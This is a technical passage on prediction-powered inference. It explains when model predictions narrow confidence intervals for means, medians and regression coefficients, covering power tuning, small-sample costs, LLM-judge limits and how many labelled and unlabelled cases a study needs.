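Zrnic found that PPBoot gave much narrower intervals than the original method for median gene expression, but did not derive a reason. The variance formulas suggest a possible reason. Suppose that blood pressure is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, and that a model's predictions are all exactly 5 mmHg too high. In every labelled resample, the median prediction is then exactly 5 above the median outcome. PPBoot's correction term is always −5, so with unlimited unlabelled data its interval shrinks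 to a point. The original method compares both outcomes and predictions with the same candidate median, m. When m is the true median, about 10% of patients have an outcome at or below m and a prediction above it. The number of such patients varies from sample to sample, which leaves an interval about 60% as wide as the classical one.

Other errors favour the original method. If every prediction is on the correct side of the true median but three times as far from it as the outcome, the comparisons with the true median are all correct, and the original method's interval shrinks to a point. PPBoot's interval is twice as wide as the classical one, because the median of the predictions varies three times as much as the median of the outcomes. The errors in the gene-expression data may have been mostly of a kind that favours PPBoot, but this is a conjecture.

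Regression coefficients can differ for a similar reason. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) corrects the equation, and the variance of its estimate depends on how much the product of prediction error and features varies. If a model overestimates height by 2 cm for each year of age, that product varies between children, so the error adds noise. PPBoot corrects the estimate instead, which removes this noise completely because the error raises the slope by exactly 2 in both samples. But Kluger and colleagues, who also correct the estimate, describe a situation where the *PPI++* method is more efficient.

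### The limit set by the features

A better model can reduce the residual variance only so far. The best possible prediction of Y from the features is E[Y | X], the average outcome among all cases with the same features. The variance of the outcome splits into the part that this average explains and the part that remains:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have features that imply a 10% risk of some condition, and the other half have features that imply a 50% risk. A perfect model would predict 0.1 for the first half and 0.5 for the second. The outcome has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The predictions explain 0.04 of this, and the remaining 0.17 is variation between patients that the features cannot predict. Even this perfect model makes the interval only 10% narrower.

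Lee and Kim show that this remaining variance is a lower limit for other methods too. They derive the *semiparametric efficiency bound*, the smallest large-sample variance that an estimator can have when we know that labels are missing at random but assume almost nothing else about the population. The bound applies to *regular* estimators, which exclude those that do unusually well for a few populations at the expense of others. For a mean with unlimited unlabelled data, the bound is E[Var(Y | X)]/n. The basic prediction-powered estimate reaches it if the model predicts E[Y | X].

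For other statistics, Lee and Kim require the model to reproduce the average contribution of cases with the same features. Zou and colleagues explain that predicting E[Y | X] achieves this if the influence function is linear in Y, as it is for means and regression coefficients. They add that real models almost never match E[Y | X] exactly.

A median does not satisfy the linearity condition. The ideal model for estimating a median would predict the probability that a case lies above it, which is different from predicting the average outcome. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.9, the bound allows an interval 37% narrower than the classical one, but PPBoot's interval is only 27% narrower, even with perfect predictions of E[Y | X].

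Researchers often have the model's predictions but not the features behind them. Chen and colleagues note that the best available predictor of the outcome is then E[Y | f], the average outcome among cases with the same prediction. In their study of blood pressure in a US health survey, the features were weak and the gains were modest. A model using only age had a squared correlation of 0.22 with blood pressure. Adding sex, race, body mass index and waist circumference raised it to 0.24 with a linear model and 0.26 with a random forest, a more flexible method. The number of labels needed fell from 187 to 149 with age alone and to 142 with the random forest. The small difference between the two richer models suggests that the features limited the gain more than the choice of model did.

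### When a judge is no better than the model it evaluates

Dorner and colleagues derive another limit, which depends on the judge's ability instead of the features. The researcher wants to estimate the share of the evaluated model's answers that are correct. The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the prediction is the judge's verdict, also 1 or 0. They prove that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are, the squared correlation between verdicts and outcomes is at most one half. Even with unlimited verdicts and the best weight, using the judge can then save at most half of the labels or, with the same number of labels, make the interval at most about 29% narrower.

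The reason resembles the problem with rare diseases. Suppose a strong model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its 100 failures are the rare outcome, and a judge that is right no more than 90% of the time makes at least 100 mistakes. The most useful judge of this kind would catch all 100 failures and also reject 100 correct answers. Its squared correlation with the outcome would be 0.44, which would reduce the number of labels needed by 44%. As failures become rarer, the reduction from such a judge approaches one half. If the judge instead missed 50 failures and rejected 50 correct answers, the reduction would be only about 20%.

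These figures assume the best weight. With a weight of 1, as in basic PPBoot, no gain is possible under the same conditions. If the share of mistakes is e, the gap between the mean verdict and the mean outcome is at most e, so the formula for the residual variance gives a value of at least e(1 − e). Since e is at least the model's failure rate and at most one half, e(1 − e) is at least the variance of the outcome.

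The proof covers every unbiased estimator that uses only the verdicts and the correct marks, provided the researcher chooses at random which answers to label. A method that also used the content of the questions could do better. For judges that report probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for the weighted prediction-powered estimate. In their experiments, using probabilities increased the savings.

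They tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, using models available in 2024. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings stayed below one half except when the strongest judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the savings also slightly exceeded one half for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

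The limit on label savings rises as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can save up to three-quarters of the labels. A judge can be more reliable than a stronger model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised evaluator.

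## Weighting the predictions, and what the weighting costs

Predictions on the wrong scale can widen the interval even when they contain plenty of information about the outcome. Multiplying the prediction terms by a *prediction weight*, λ, has the same effect as rescaling the model:

weighted estimate = labelled mean of Y + λ × (unlabelled mean of f − labelled mean of f)

A weight of 0 gives the classical estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the basic prediction-powered one. Any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate right on average, because the two mean predictions cancel in expectation. The weight therefore affects only the variance. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *power tuning*, which uses the data to choose the weight that gives the smallest variance.

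### The best weight for a mean

The variance of the weighted estimate is:

Var(Y)/n + λ² × Var(f) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × Cov(Y, f)/n

The second term is the noise that the predictions add, and the third is the shared luck that they remove. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

This is the slope of Y on f, multiplied by N/(n + N) to allow for noise in the unlabelled average. Putting λ* back into the variance gives:

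smallest variance = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

The slope has dropped out, leaving only the correlation ρ, so it no longer matters if the predictions are on the wrong scale. A negative correlation is as useful as a positive one of the same size, because the best weight is then negative too.

The table applies these formulas to three classifiers from earlier examples, with 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled patients. Widths are relative to the classical interval.

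| Classifier | Best weight | Width with weight 1 | Width with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity 0.9, condition in 40% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity and specificity 0.7, condition in 40% | 0.38 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity and specificity 0.9, condition in 2% | 0.15 | 2.16 | 0.94 |

Weighting makes two harmful classifiers slightly helpful, but it cannot do more because their correlations with the outcome are low. It does little for a model that predicts E[Y | X], because that model's slope is already 1.

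For a regression with several coefficients, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the single weight that minimises the sum of the coefficients' variances. The variance of one coefficient can therefore rise while the total falls. They also suggest keeping the weight between 0 and 1 for models such as logistic regression, because the function that defines the estimate may not be convex outside that range, which makes its minimum harder to find.

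### How PPBoot finds the weight

Nobody knows the true covariance, so the researcher has to estimate the weight. Zrnic does this by running the bootstrap twice. Each round of the first run resamples both samples as usual, then stores the statistic for the labelled outcomes, the labelled predictions and the unlabelled predictions. The estimated weight comes from how these three numbers vary across the rounds:

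λ̂ = Cov(labelled predictions, labelled outcomes) / (Var(labelled predictions) + Var(unlabelled predictions))

The second run is ordinary PPBoot, except that it multiplies both prediction terms by λ̂. The weight stays the same in every round.

In the three invented rounds from the galaxy example, the labelled outcomes varied more than the labelled predictions, so λ̂ would be about 1.9. With that weight, the stored results would span 0.013 instead of 0.043. Three rounds are far too few for a real analysis, but the calculation is the same with a thousand.

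For a mean, the formula is λ* with sample quantities in place of population quantities. The same formula applies to a median or a correlation without a new derivation, because the resampled statistics already show how the three terms vary.

### A simulation with three levels of noise

Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated power tuning in 2023 with a simulation. The outcome Y had a standard normal distribution, and the predictions were Y plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. They used 10,000 unlabelled cases, varied the number of labelled cases, and computed 90% intervals in 100 trials for each setting. The unweighted interval was much narrower than the classical one when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, about as wide at 1, and wider at 2.

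The formulas explain why. Since f is Y plus noise, Y − f contains only the noise, so the residual variance is 0.01, 1 or 4. The variance of the outcome is 1, which is why the middle case is almost a tie. With 100 labels, the formulas give these widths relative to the classical interval:

| Noise | Correlation | Best weight | Unweighted width | Weighted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
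| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.01 | 0.90 |

Weighting helps most in the middle row, where basic PPBoot would gain nothing from predictions that explain half of the variance. Angelopoulos and colleagues say the tuned interval behaves like the classical one at the highest noise level, although by the formula it should be about 10% narrower.

The design favours tuning because it adds noise to the outcome, which makes the predictions more spread out than the outcomes. A model trained to minimise squared error usually gives predictions that are less spread out than the outcomes. Such a model would have a slope closer to 1 and less need for a weight.

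### The price of estimating the weight

*PPI++* says in its abstract that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". The theorem behind this claim applies to large samples. As the number of labels grows, the estimated weight approaches λ*, which gives a variance no larger than the classical one. But researchers most want help from predictions when they have few labels, and they must then use those few labels to estimate both the mean and the weight.

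Mani and colleagues derive the variance of the tuned estimate for a fixed number of labels. They assume an unlimited unlabelled sample, which leaves only the covariance to estimate, and they study two versions. The single-sample version uses all n labels for both the weight and the mean. The cross-fitted version splits the labels into halves, applies the weight from each half to the other, and averages the two results.

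When outcomes and predictions follow a joint normal distribution, their result simplifies to:

tuned variance / classical variance = 1 + [1 − (m − 2)ρ²] / (m − 1)

Here m is n for the single-sample version and n/2 for the cross-fitted one. The ratio is below 1 only if the absolute value of the correlation is greater than 1/√(m − 2).

| Labels | Correlation needed, single-sample | Correlation needed, cross-fitted | Variance added by useless predictions, single-sample | Variance added by useless predictions, cross-fitted |
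|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The last two columns are 1/(n − 1) and 2/(n − 2). If the predictions are unrelated to the outcome, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight is almost never exactly zero. It might be 0.2 in one labelled sample and −0.2 in the next. Any nonzero weight adds a multiple of the gap between two mean predictions to the estimate, and that gap is pure noise. For the cross-fitted version, 2/(n − 2) does not require normal data.

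Mani and colleagues also derive the cross-fitted variance for almost any distribution. It is the classical variance, minus a gain, plus a loss, plus a smaller term that arises because each half supplies a weight for the other. The gain is Cov(Y, f)²/(n × Var(f)). The loss has the same form, with the mean squared error of the estimated covariance in place of the squared covariance. Tuning therefore increases the variance whenever the typical error in the estimated covariance is larger than the covariance itself. Large-sample theory omits the loss because it shrinks as 1/n², while the gain shrinks as 1/n.

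A finite unlabelled sample barely changes the threshold. For the single-sample version with normal data, n labels and N unlabelled cases, the threshold becomes 1/√(n − 2 − 8(n − 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 labels and only 100 unlabelled cases, it is 0.105 instead of 0.101.

Simulation researchers had encountered the same problem with control variates. Mani and colleagues note that their single-sample threshold corresponds exactly to a result Lavenberg and Welch published in 1981.

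They then tested the estimates on data from AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. The outcome was whether part of a protein is intrinsically disordered, meaning it has no stable shape. They drew 50,000 small labelled samples for each setting and treated the remaining data as unlabelled. Although the correlation between outcomes and predictions was 0.81, the single-sample estimate had a lower mean squared error than the classical one only when n was at least 10, and the cross-fitted estimate only when n was at least 20. The formula for normal data gives thresholds of about 4 and 8. On the galaxy data, the tuned estimates began to help at n = 6 and n = 12. The normal-data thresholds are therefore too low for at least some yes-or-no outcomes.

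### Why the interval looks narrower anyway

A researcher cannot detect this loss by comparing the widths of the two intervals. The usual variance estimate treats the estimated weight as though the researcher had known it in advance. With unlimited unlabelled data, it reduces to:

[sample variance of Y − (sample covariance)² / Var(f)] / n

The formula subtracts a square from the classical variance estimate, so the result can never be larger than that estimate, even when the sample covariance differs from zero only by chance. With normal data, 20 labels and useless predictions, the single-sample variance is 5.3% above the classical variance, but its estimate is on average 5.3% below it. The claim that tuned intervals always improve on classical ones is therefore true of their reported width, whether or not the point estimate is any better.

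Another common method computes the sample variance of Y − λf directly. Mani and colleagues show that it also gives a lower estimate than the classical method, unless the predictions vary more than twice as much in the labelled sample as in the population.

Coverage falls as a result. In the AlphaFold test with 20 labels, the single-sample intervals contained the true value in 87% of draws, less often than the classical or cross-fitted intervals did. For normal data with the same correlation and number of labels, the estimated variance would average about 60% of the true variance. That alone would lower the coverage of a 95% interval to about 87%, and of a 90% interval to about 80%.

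Mani and colleagues also added noise to the AlphaFold predictions, which reduced the correlation to 0.48. The cross-fitted intervals widened enough to match the coverage of the classical ones, but the single-sample intervals still had lower coverage. However, the single-sample estimate tended to have a lower mean squared error than the cross-fitted one. A researcher with very few labels may therefore have to choose between a more accurate estimate and an interval with more reliable coverage.

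Using the labels twice also introduces a small bias unless the data are normally distributed. For the hospital's better classifier and 100 labels, their formula gives a bias of about −0.001, which is negligible compared with a standard error of 0.030.

These results are consistent with the large-sample theorem, and Mani and colleagues point out that the threshold may be easy to meet. With 100 labels, the cross-fitted version needs a correlation of only 0.14 if the data are normal. Predictions close to the threshold would help little, since a correlation of 0.2 narrows the interval by only 2% even when the researcher knows the best weight. With 100 labels, tuning the weight with useless predictions adds only 1% or 2% to the variance. The problem is more serious with 10 or 20 labels, particularly for coverage.

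They advise researchers to estimate in advance how good the predictions are likely to be. For yes-or-no predictions, researchers give plausible ranges for the share of positive predictions and for how often positive and negative predictions are correct. They can then use the formulas to find the method with the lowest variance. In the paper's example, no method was best across the whole plausible range with 20 labels, but the cross-fitted tuned estimate was best across the whole range with 50.

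### Fixed and refitted weights in the bootstrap

Mani and colleagues studied intervals from formulas, but the same reasoning applies to PPBoot. For a given dataset, the variance of PPBoot's stored results is a quadratic function of λ, and the first run chooses the λ that minimizes it. Because a weight of zero gives the classical bootstrap, the tuned results cannot have a larger variance than the classical ones, apart from noise due to the finite number of rounds. Zrnic says tuning is meant to ensure that using predictions "never leads to wider intervals". The procedure is designed in a way that almost guarantees this, even when the predictions have made the estimate worse.

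For a mean with unlimited unlabelled data, PPBoot's weight is the slope from an ordinary regression of outcomes on predictions in the labelled sample. If the data are normal, regression theory implies that PPBoot understates the variance by more than the classical bootstrap does: its bootstrap variance is on average (n − 3)/n times the true variance, compared with (n − 1)/n for the classical bootstrap.

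| Labels | Shortfall in standard error, classical bootstrap | Shortfall in standard error, tuned PPBoot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

This shortfall does not depend on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.81, it is much smaller than the shortfall of the formula-based interval. This is because PPBoot estimates the covariance and the variance of the labelled predictions from the same cases, so the errors in the two estimates partly cancel.

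Part of the shortfall arises because PPBoot keeps the weight fixed, so the stored results do not reflect that a different labelled sample would have given a different weight. The resulting error in the estimate is the error in the weight multiplied by the gap between the two mean predictions. In the earlier hospital example, the gap was 0.048 for a sample with 46 sick patients instead of 40. With 100 labels, the weight's standard error is about 0.06, so this error is about 0.003, which is small compared with the estimate's standard error of 0.030. With 20 labels, a typical gap is 0.11 and the weight's standard error is about 0.14. Including this error would then increase the estimate's standard error by about 3%, or by 10% if the gap were twice as large.

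The obvious remedy is to estimate the weight again in every resample. Chen, Bai and Zhu (2026), in *Covariance-Calibrated Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this for a related estimator of regression coefficients, which uses a matrix of weights instead of a single number. Each bootstrap draw repeats the whole calculation, including the covariances, the weights and an initial regression on the labelled data. They prove that the resulting intervals have the right coverage in large samples.

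They also ran simulations comparing 95% intervals from a formula with 95% intervals from a bootstrap that refits the weights. With 50 labels and 20 coefficients, the formula-based interval covered the true value 78% of the time and the bootstrap interval 93%. The formula-based interval was 45% as wide as one from ordinary regression on the labelled data, and the bootstrap interval was 72% as wide. Much of the formula-based interval's apparent gain in precision therefore came from understating the uncertainty.

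These figures combine the effect of refitting with that of a deliberate extension to the bootstrap interval. If the coefficient computed from the unlabelled predictions lies outside the interval, the nearer end moves three-quarters of the way towards it. With 2,000 labels and two coefficients, the extended interval was 38% wider than the one from ordinary regression, although the formula-based interval already covered the true value 94.6% of the time.

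Refitting the weight in each round of PPBoot would take little computation for a mean, because the covariance and variances can be calculated directly from each resample. For a median or another statistic without a simple formula, Zrnic's method uses a bootstrap to estimate the weight. Refitting would then require a bootstrap inside every round, or about a million resamples if the inner and outer bootstraps each used 1,000.

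### Using predictions only where they help

A single weight applies equally to every prediction, although a model may be informative about some cases and misleading about others. Xu and Sun (2026) propose *filtered prediction-powered inference* in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* This method keeps the predictions for some kinds of cases and sets the rest to zero. The same rule applies to both samples, so the two prediction terms still cancel on average. The labelled mean still includes every outcome.

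In their example, a feature X is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, the outcome is X plus noise, and the model predicts (X − 1)² − 1. The prediction rises with the outcome when X is above 1 and falls as the outcome rises when X is below 1. The two halves cancel, so the overall covariance and the best single weight are both zero. If the researcher keeps only the predictions for cases with X above 1, the covariance becomes positive. With unlimited unlabelled data, the estimate's variance then falls by 1/(2πn), or about 0.16/n.

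If the noise has a variance of 1, the interval becomes only about 4% narrower, while using X itself as the prediction would make it 29% narrower. The filter recovers just part of the information in the features that the model doesn't use, and a better model could recover more.

To estimate a mean, Xu and Sun first shift the predictions so that they average zero. They then keep a case only if its shifted prediction has the same sign as the expected outcome for cases like it minus the overall mean. They prove that, with the best weight, this filtering gives a strictly smaller variance than weighting all the predictions, as long as the overall covariance is not negative and the rule keeps some cases but not all.

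This method also has a drawback, because the researcher must learn from the labelled data which cases to keep. Xu and Sun argue that the drawback is small, since the rule needs only the sign of a difference and not its size. Still, their large-sample result requires the share of wrongly classified cases to shrink faster than 1/√n. Researchers can avoid this condition by learning the rule from one part of the labelled sample and estimating the mean from the other, but that leaves fewer labels for the estimate.

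In one of the simulations, the cases fall into four equally common groups with mean outcomes of −2, −1, 5 and 10. The weakest model's predictions have a correlation of only 0.03 with the outcome, so applying a single weight to them narrows the interval very little. The filter keeps only the predictions for the group with a mean of 10. If the researcher knew the right rule and weight, the interval would be about 42% narrower than the classical one. However, someone who knew each case's group could ignore the model, average the labelled outcomes within each group and combine the averages according to the groups' shares of the population. With many unlabelled cases, that would narrow the interval by about 80%.

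Filtering is more attractive when the features are hard to summarise, as with text. Xu and Sun tested it on human votes from LMArena, a platform where people compare answers from two chatbots. They estimated how often GPT-4-1106-Preview, an older OpenAI model, won its comparisons, using predictions from GPT-5.2 as a judge. The older model won 76% of the 5,360 comparisons that did not end in a tie. The judge agreed with the human voters in 72% of them, whereas always choosing the older model would have matched the voters in 76%. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the votes was 0.18, which can narrow a tuned interval by less than 2%.

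The filter used classifiers trained to predict from the text whether the judge would agree with the human voter. With 100 to 500 labels and 1,000 or 2,000 unlabelled comparisons, the filtered estimate had a clearly lower mean squared error than the classical, unweighted and tuned estimates in every setting. The tuned estimate was only marginally better than the classical one, as its low correlation would suggest. But training the classifiers also requires human votes, which makes the method more expensive. A lower mean squared error also does not guarantee that an interval around the filtered estimate has the right coverage when there are few labels.

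## How much unlabelled data is enough

The informal argument starts from the premise that a statistic computed from N predictions varies little when N is large. To see how large N must be, return to the hospital with 100 diagnosed patients and a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, and change only the number of undiagnosed patients. Dividing the prediction-powered variance by the classical one and taking the square root gives:

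PPBoot width / classical width = √([Var(Y − f) + Var(f) × n/N] / Var(Y)) = √(0.415 + 1.015 × n/N)

The table also shows the width with the best weight, from the tuned formula.

| N/n | Unlabelled patients | Unweighted width relative to classical | Width with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 1.74 | 174 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
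| 20 | 2,000 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the first 1,000 unlabelled patients. Adding another 9,000 reduces the unweighted width only from 0.72 to 0.65, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.64.

### When the unlabelled sample is too small

With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled patients, the unweighted interval is 20% wider than the classical one, even though the classifier is correct for 90% of patients. The adjustment depends on the gap between the mean predictions in the two samples. With samples of equal size, the two means are equally noisy, so much of the gap comes from chance in which patients ended up in the unlabelled sample.

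Rearranging the break-even condition gives the smallest useful ratio:

N/n > 1 / (2 × slope − 1)

With the classifier's slope of 0.788, the unweighted interval is narrower than the classical one when there are more than 1.74 unlabelled cases for each labelled one. With a slope of 0.6, the threshold would be five, and with a slope of 0.5 or less, the unweighted interval is never narrower.

Even perfect predictions, which have a slope of 1, narrow the unweighted interval only if N is larger than n. If every prediction equals the outcome, the labelled outcomes and labelled predictions cancel, leaving the mean of the unlabelled sample. The estimate then uses the N unlabelled cases instead of the n labelled ones, which is no improvement if both samples have 100 cases.

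Weighting avoids this waste, because the best weight is smaller when there are fewer unlabelled cases. When the two samples are the same size, the best weight is half the slope. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) reports that in a simulation with 2,000 labels, the best weight rises from 0.108 at N/n = 1 to 0.196 at 10 and 0.205 at 20. For perfect predictions the best weight is N/(n + N), which is the same as pooling the two samples and counting every case equally.

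A researcher can get most of this benefit without estimating a weight, by averaging the predictions over both samples. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled patients, the interval's width is then 0.84 instead of 1.20, close to the 0.83 from the best weight.

Small unlabelled samples occur in practice. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated the rate of deforestation in the Amazon from 1,596 regions, all with known outcomes. They treated some regions as labelled and the rest as unlabelled, so N shrank as n grew. With many labels, the unweighted interval was wider than the classical one, while the tuned interval was narrower than both. If the model's slope were exactly 1, the unweighted interval would be wider than the classical one once more than 798 regions had labels.

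In *Assumption-Lean and Data-Adaptive Post-Prediction Inference*, Miao, Miao and colleagues (2024) looked for genes whose activity differs between the sexes, using data from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project, which measures gene activity in many human tissues. In the median tissue, 47% of people lack a measurement, so N/n is about 0.9. The unweighted method found fewer of these genes than the classical one. Miao and colleagues link the loss of precision to inaccurate predictions, but in about half of the tissues the unlabelled sample was so small that even perfect predictions would have widened the unweighted intervals.

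### The floor and the crossing point

As N grows, Var(f)/N approaches zero, but Var(Y − f)/n does not change. The residual variance divided by n is therefore a floor under the variance of the estimate. The two terms are equal when:

N/n = Var(f) / Var(Y − f)

For the hospital's classifier, this crossing point is 0.2436/0.0996, or about 2.4. With about 245 unlabelled patients, each term contributes half the variance, and the interval is √2 times as wide as it would be with unlimited unlabelled data. At ten times the crossing point, the interval is about 5% wider than that minimum.

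Angelopoulos and colleagues recognised the floor in their original paper, noting that the width depends mainly on the variance of the errors when N is much larger than n. Strictly, this requires N/n to be much larger than the crossing point, which can be far above 1 for a very accurate model. The next table gives unweighted widths for better classifiers in the same hospital.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Crossing point | Width at N/n = 10 | Width at N/n = 100 | Width at N/n = 1,000 | Width with unlimited N |
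|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 24 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 240 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 (perfect) | None | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |

Increasing N/n from 10 to 100 narrows the interval by 9% for the 0.9 classifier and by 40% for the 0.99 classifier. A better model leaves less variance that unlabelled data can't remove, so noise in the unlabelled average makes up more of the total, and removing that noise takes more unlabelled cases.

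With perfect predictions the residual variance is zero, and the width relative to the classical interval is √(n/N), so a hundred unlabelled cases per label give an interval one-tenth as wide. This is the only case in which the estimate is exactly the statistic computed on the unlabelled predictions, as it is in Zrnic's argument. *PPI++* similarly approximates the variance for a good model as proportional to n/N. This approximation is accurate when N/n is well below the crossing point. At N/n = 10, the 0.999 classifier gives nearly the same width as perfect predictions, but at 1,000 its interval is more than twice as wide as the one from perfect predictions.

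Weak features have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of patients with a 10% or 50% risk, the crossing point for a perfect model is 0.04/0.17, or 0.24. At N/n = 2.4, the interval is already within 5% of its minimum width, and that minimum is only 10% below the classical width. A larger database would hardly narrow the interval further, so the study needs better features or more labels.

### One more label or thousands more predictions

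With 100 diagnosed and 10,000 undiagnosed patients, one more diagnosis reduces the variance of the estimate from 0.001020 to 0.001010. The hospital would need predictions for about 6,800 more undiagnosed patients to get the same reduction, and about 40,000 more to match two diagnoses. No number of predictions could match three diagnoses, because three reduce the variance by more than Var(f)/N, which is the most that extra predictions could remove.

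With only 100 undiagnosed patients, the comparison reverses, and one more prediction reduces the variance of the unweighted estimate more than twice as much as one more diagnosis does.

If both kinds of data cost money, the researcher can choose n and N together. For the unweighted estimate and a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when:

N/n = √(crossing point × cost of a label / cost of an unlabelled case)

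If a diagnosis costs 100 times as much as collecting the features and making a prediction, the best ratio of unlabelled to labelled records is about 16 for the 0.9 classifier and 49 for the 0.99 classifier. Because this ratio grows with the square root of the relative cost, even a large difference in cost justifies only a moderately large ratio. If the hospital already holds the records and predictions cost almost nothing, it should use all the records.

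### Planning the number of labels

Chen and colleagues start from the situation where N is fixed, because in many biomedical studies the experiment determines how many unlabelled cases there are. The planner has to decide how many labels are needed to detect a difference of size Δ from some reference value. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a test at the 5% level, a classical study needs about:

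n_c = 7.85 × Var(Y) / Δ²

One rule of thumb is that predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a share equal to R², meaning here the squared correlation ρ² between predictions and outcomes. Predictions that explain half of the variance would halve the number of labels. The rule follows from the variance of the tuned estimate when the number of unlabelled cases, N, is much larger than the number of labelled cases, n, so it also requires a weight on the predictions close to the best one. In one simulation, outcomes and predictions had the same variance and a correlation of 0.7, and there were 5,000 unlabelled cases. The classical test needed 197 labels, the unweighted test 123 and the tuned test 102. The tuned test's reduction of 48% is close to the 49% that the rule predicts.

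For a fixed N, they solve the tuned variance formula for n. Written in terms of n_c, the result is:

n = ½ × [n_c − N + √((n_c − N)² + 4 × N × n_c × (1 − ρ²))]

With useless predictions, this gives n = n_c. With perfect predictions and N smaller than n_c, it gives n = n_c − N, so each unlabelled case replaces one label.

A study of the pancreas shows how far the two calculations can differ. Chen and colleagues wanted to compare the shares of beta cells, which produce insulin, and alpha cells, which produce another hormone. A classical study required 785 labels to detect a change of 0.10 in the difference between the shares. Chen and colleagues trained three models on part of the data and planned for 500 unlabelled cells.

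| Information used by the model | ρ² | Labels by the rule of thumb | Labels by the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which donor the cell came from | 0.14 | 674 | 740 |
| Activity of the insulin gene | 0.97 | 26 | 325 |
| Activity of 20 genes | 0.98 | 13 | 306 |

The rule fails badly for the two accurate models because 500 unlabelled cells are far too few. With 500, even perfect predictions would leave 285 cells to label. According to the formula, 2,000 unlabelled cells would reduce the number of labelled cells needed with the insulin-gene model from 325 to about 41. Chen and colleagues checked the plans for 500 unlabelled cells by drawing repeatedly from cells they had set aside, and detected the difference in 83% to 84% of draws, slightly above the 80% target.

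The rule works much better for a weak model with many unlabelled cases. For the age-only model in the blood-pressure study, with 2,000 unlabelled people, the rule gives 146 labels and the full formula gives 149.

A planner must also guess the correlation before the study, and when the expected correlation is high, an optimistic guess can greatly reduce the chance of detecting the difference. Suppose that N is very large and the planner expects a correlation of 0.9, but it turns out to be 0.8. The predictions then leave 36% of the outcome's variance unexplained instead of 19%, and the chance of detecting the difference falls from 80% to about 53%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend planning with a cautious estimate.

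### How well the formulas hold up in simulations

To test the formulas, Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each of many combinations of n, N and prediction quality. The calculated and simulated chances of detecting a difference were usually close, but they differed noticeably with fewer than about 20 labels. For a yes-or-no outcome with 20 labels, 500 unlabelled cases and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, the formula overestimated the chance by about 10%. In roughly 36% of such samples, the classifier makes no mistakes on the labelled cases, which leaves very little information about the variance of its errors. The calculated and simulated chances also differed when outcomes were strongly skewed, by 14 percentage points in the worst case, which had 50 labels.

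In an experiment that held n at 50 and varied N/n from 1 to 100, tuned predictions achieved most of their gain by a ratio of 10 to 20. This follows from the formula for tuned predictions, in which the reduction in variance is N/(n + N) of its maximum, whatever the correlation. That share is 91% at a ratio of 10 and 95% at 20.

A ratio of 20 unlabelled examples to each labelled one is not enough for every model. At a correlation of 0.9, the highest discussed for this test, that ratio leaves the interval about 10% wider than its minimum, the width it would have with unlimited unlabelled data. For predictions with a squared correlation of 0.98, like those from the 20-gene model, the interval would still be about 1.8 times its minimum width. A ratio of 20 misses about 5% of the possible reduction in variance, and although this is small compared with the classical variance, it is large compared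 with the variance that remains when predictions are this accurate.

Miao and colleagues varied the size of the unlabelled sample in simulations that estimated regression coefficients instead of means. They used 500 labelled cases and between 500 and 10,000 unlabelled ones, so N/n ranged from 1 to 20, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The outcome depended weakly on ten features and strongly on another variable, which the prediction model could use but the regression left out. The predictions came from a random forest trained on 1,000 separate cases.

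Coverage stayed close to 95% for every method and every unlabelled sample size N, so a small unlabelled sample changed the intervals' width but did not make them invalid. The unweighted intervals could be wider than the classical ones when unlabelled cases were scarce or predictions were poor. Miao and colleagues' method, which chooses a separate weight for each coefficient, gave narrower intervals than the classical method, and the difference grew with N.

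For the linear regression, the variance formula suggests that a model that perfectly predicted the average outcome from all the available variables would give an interval as wide as the classical one at N/n = 1 without a weight. At N/n = 20, its interval would be about 62% as wide as the classical one. The random forest's predictions were less informative than such a model's because it had to learn the relationship from 1,000 cases.

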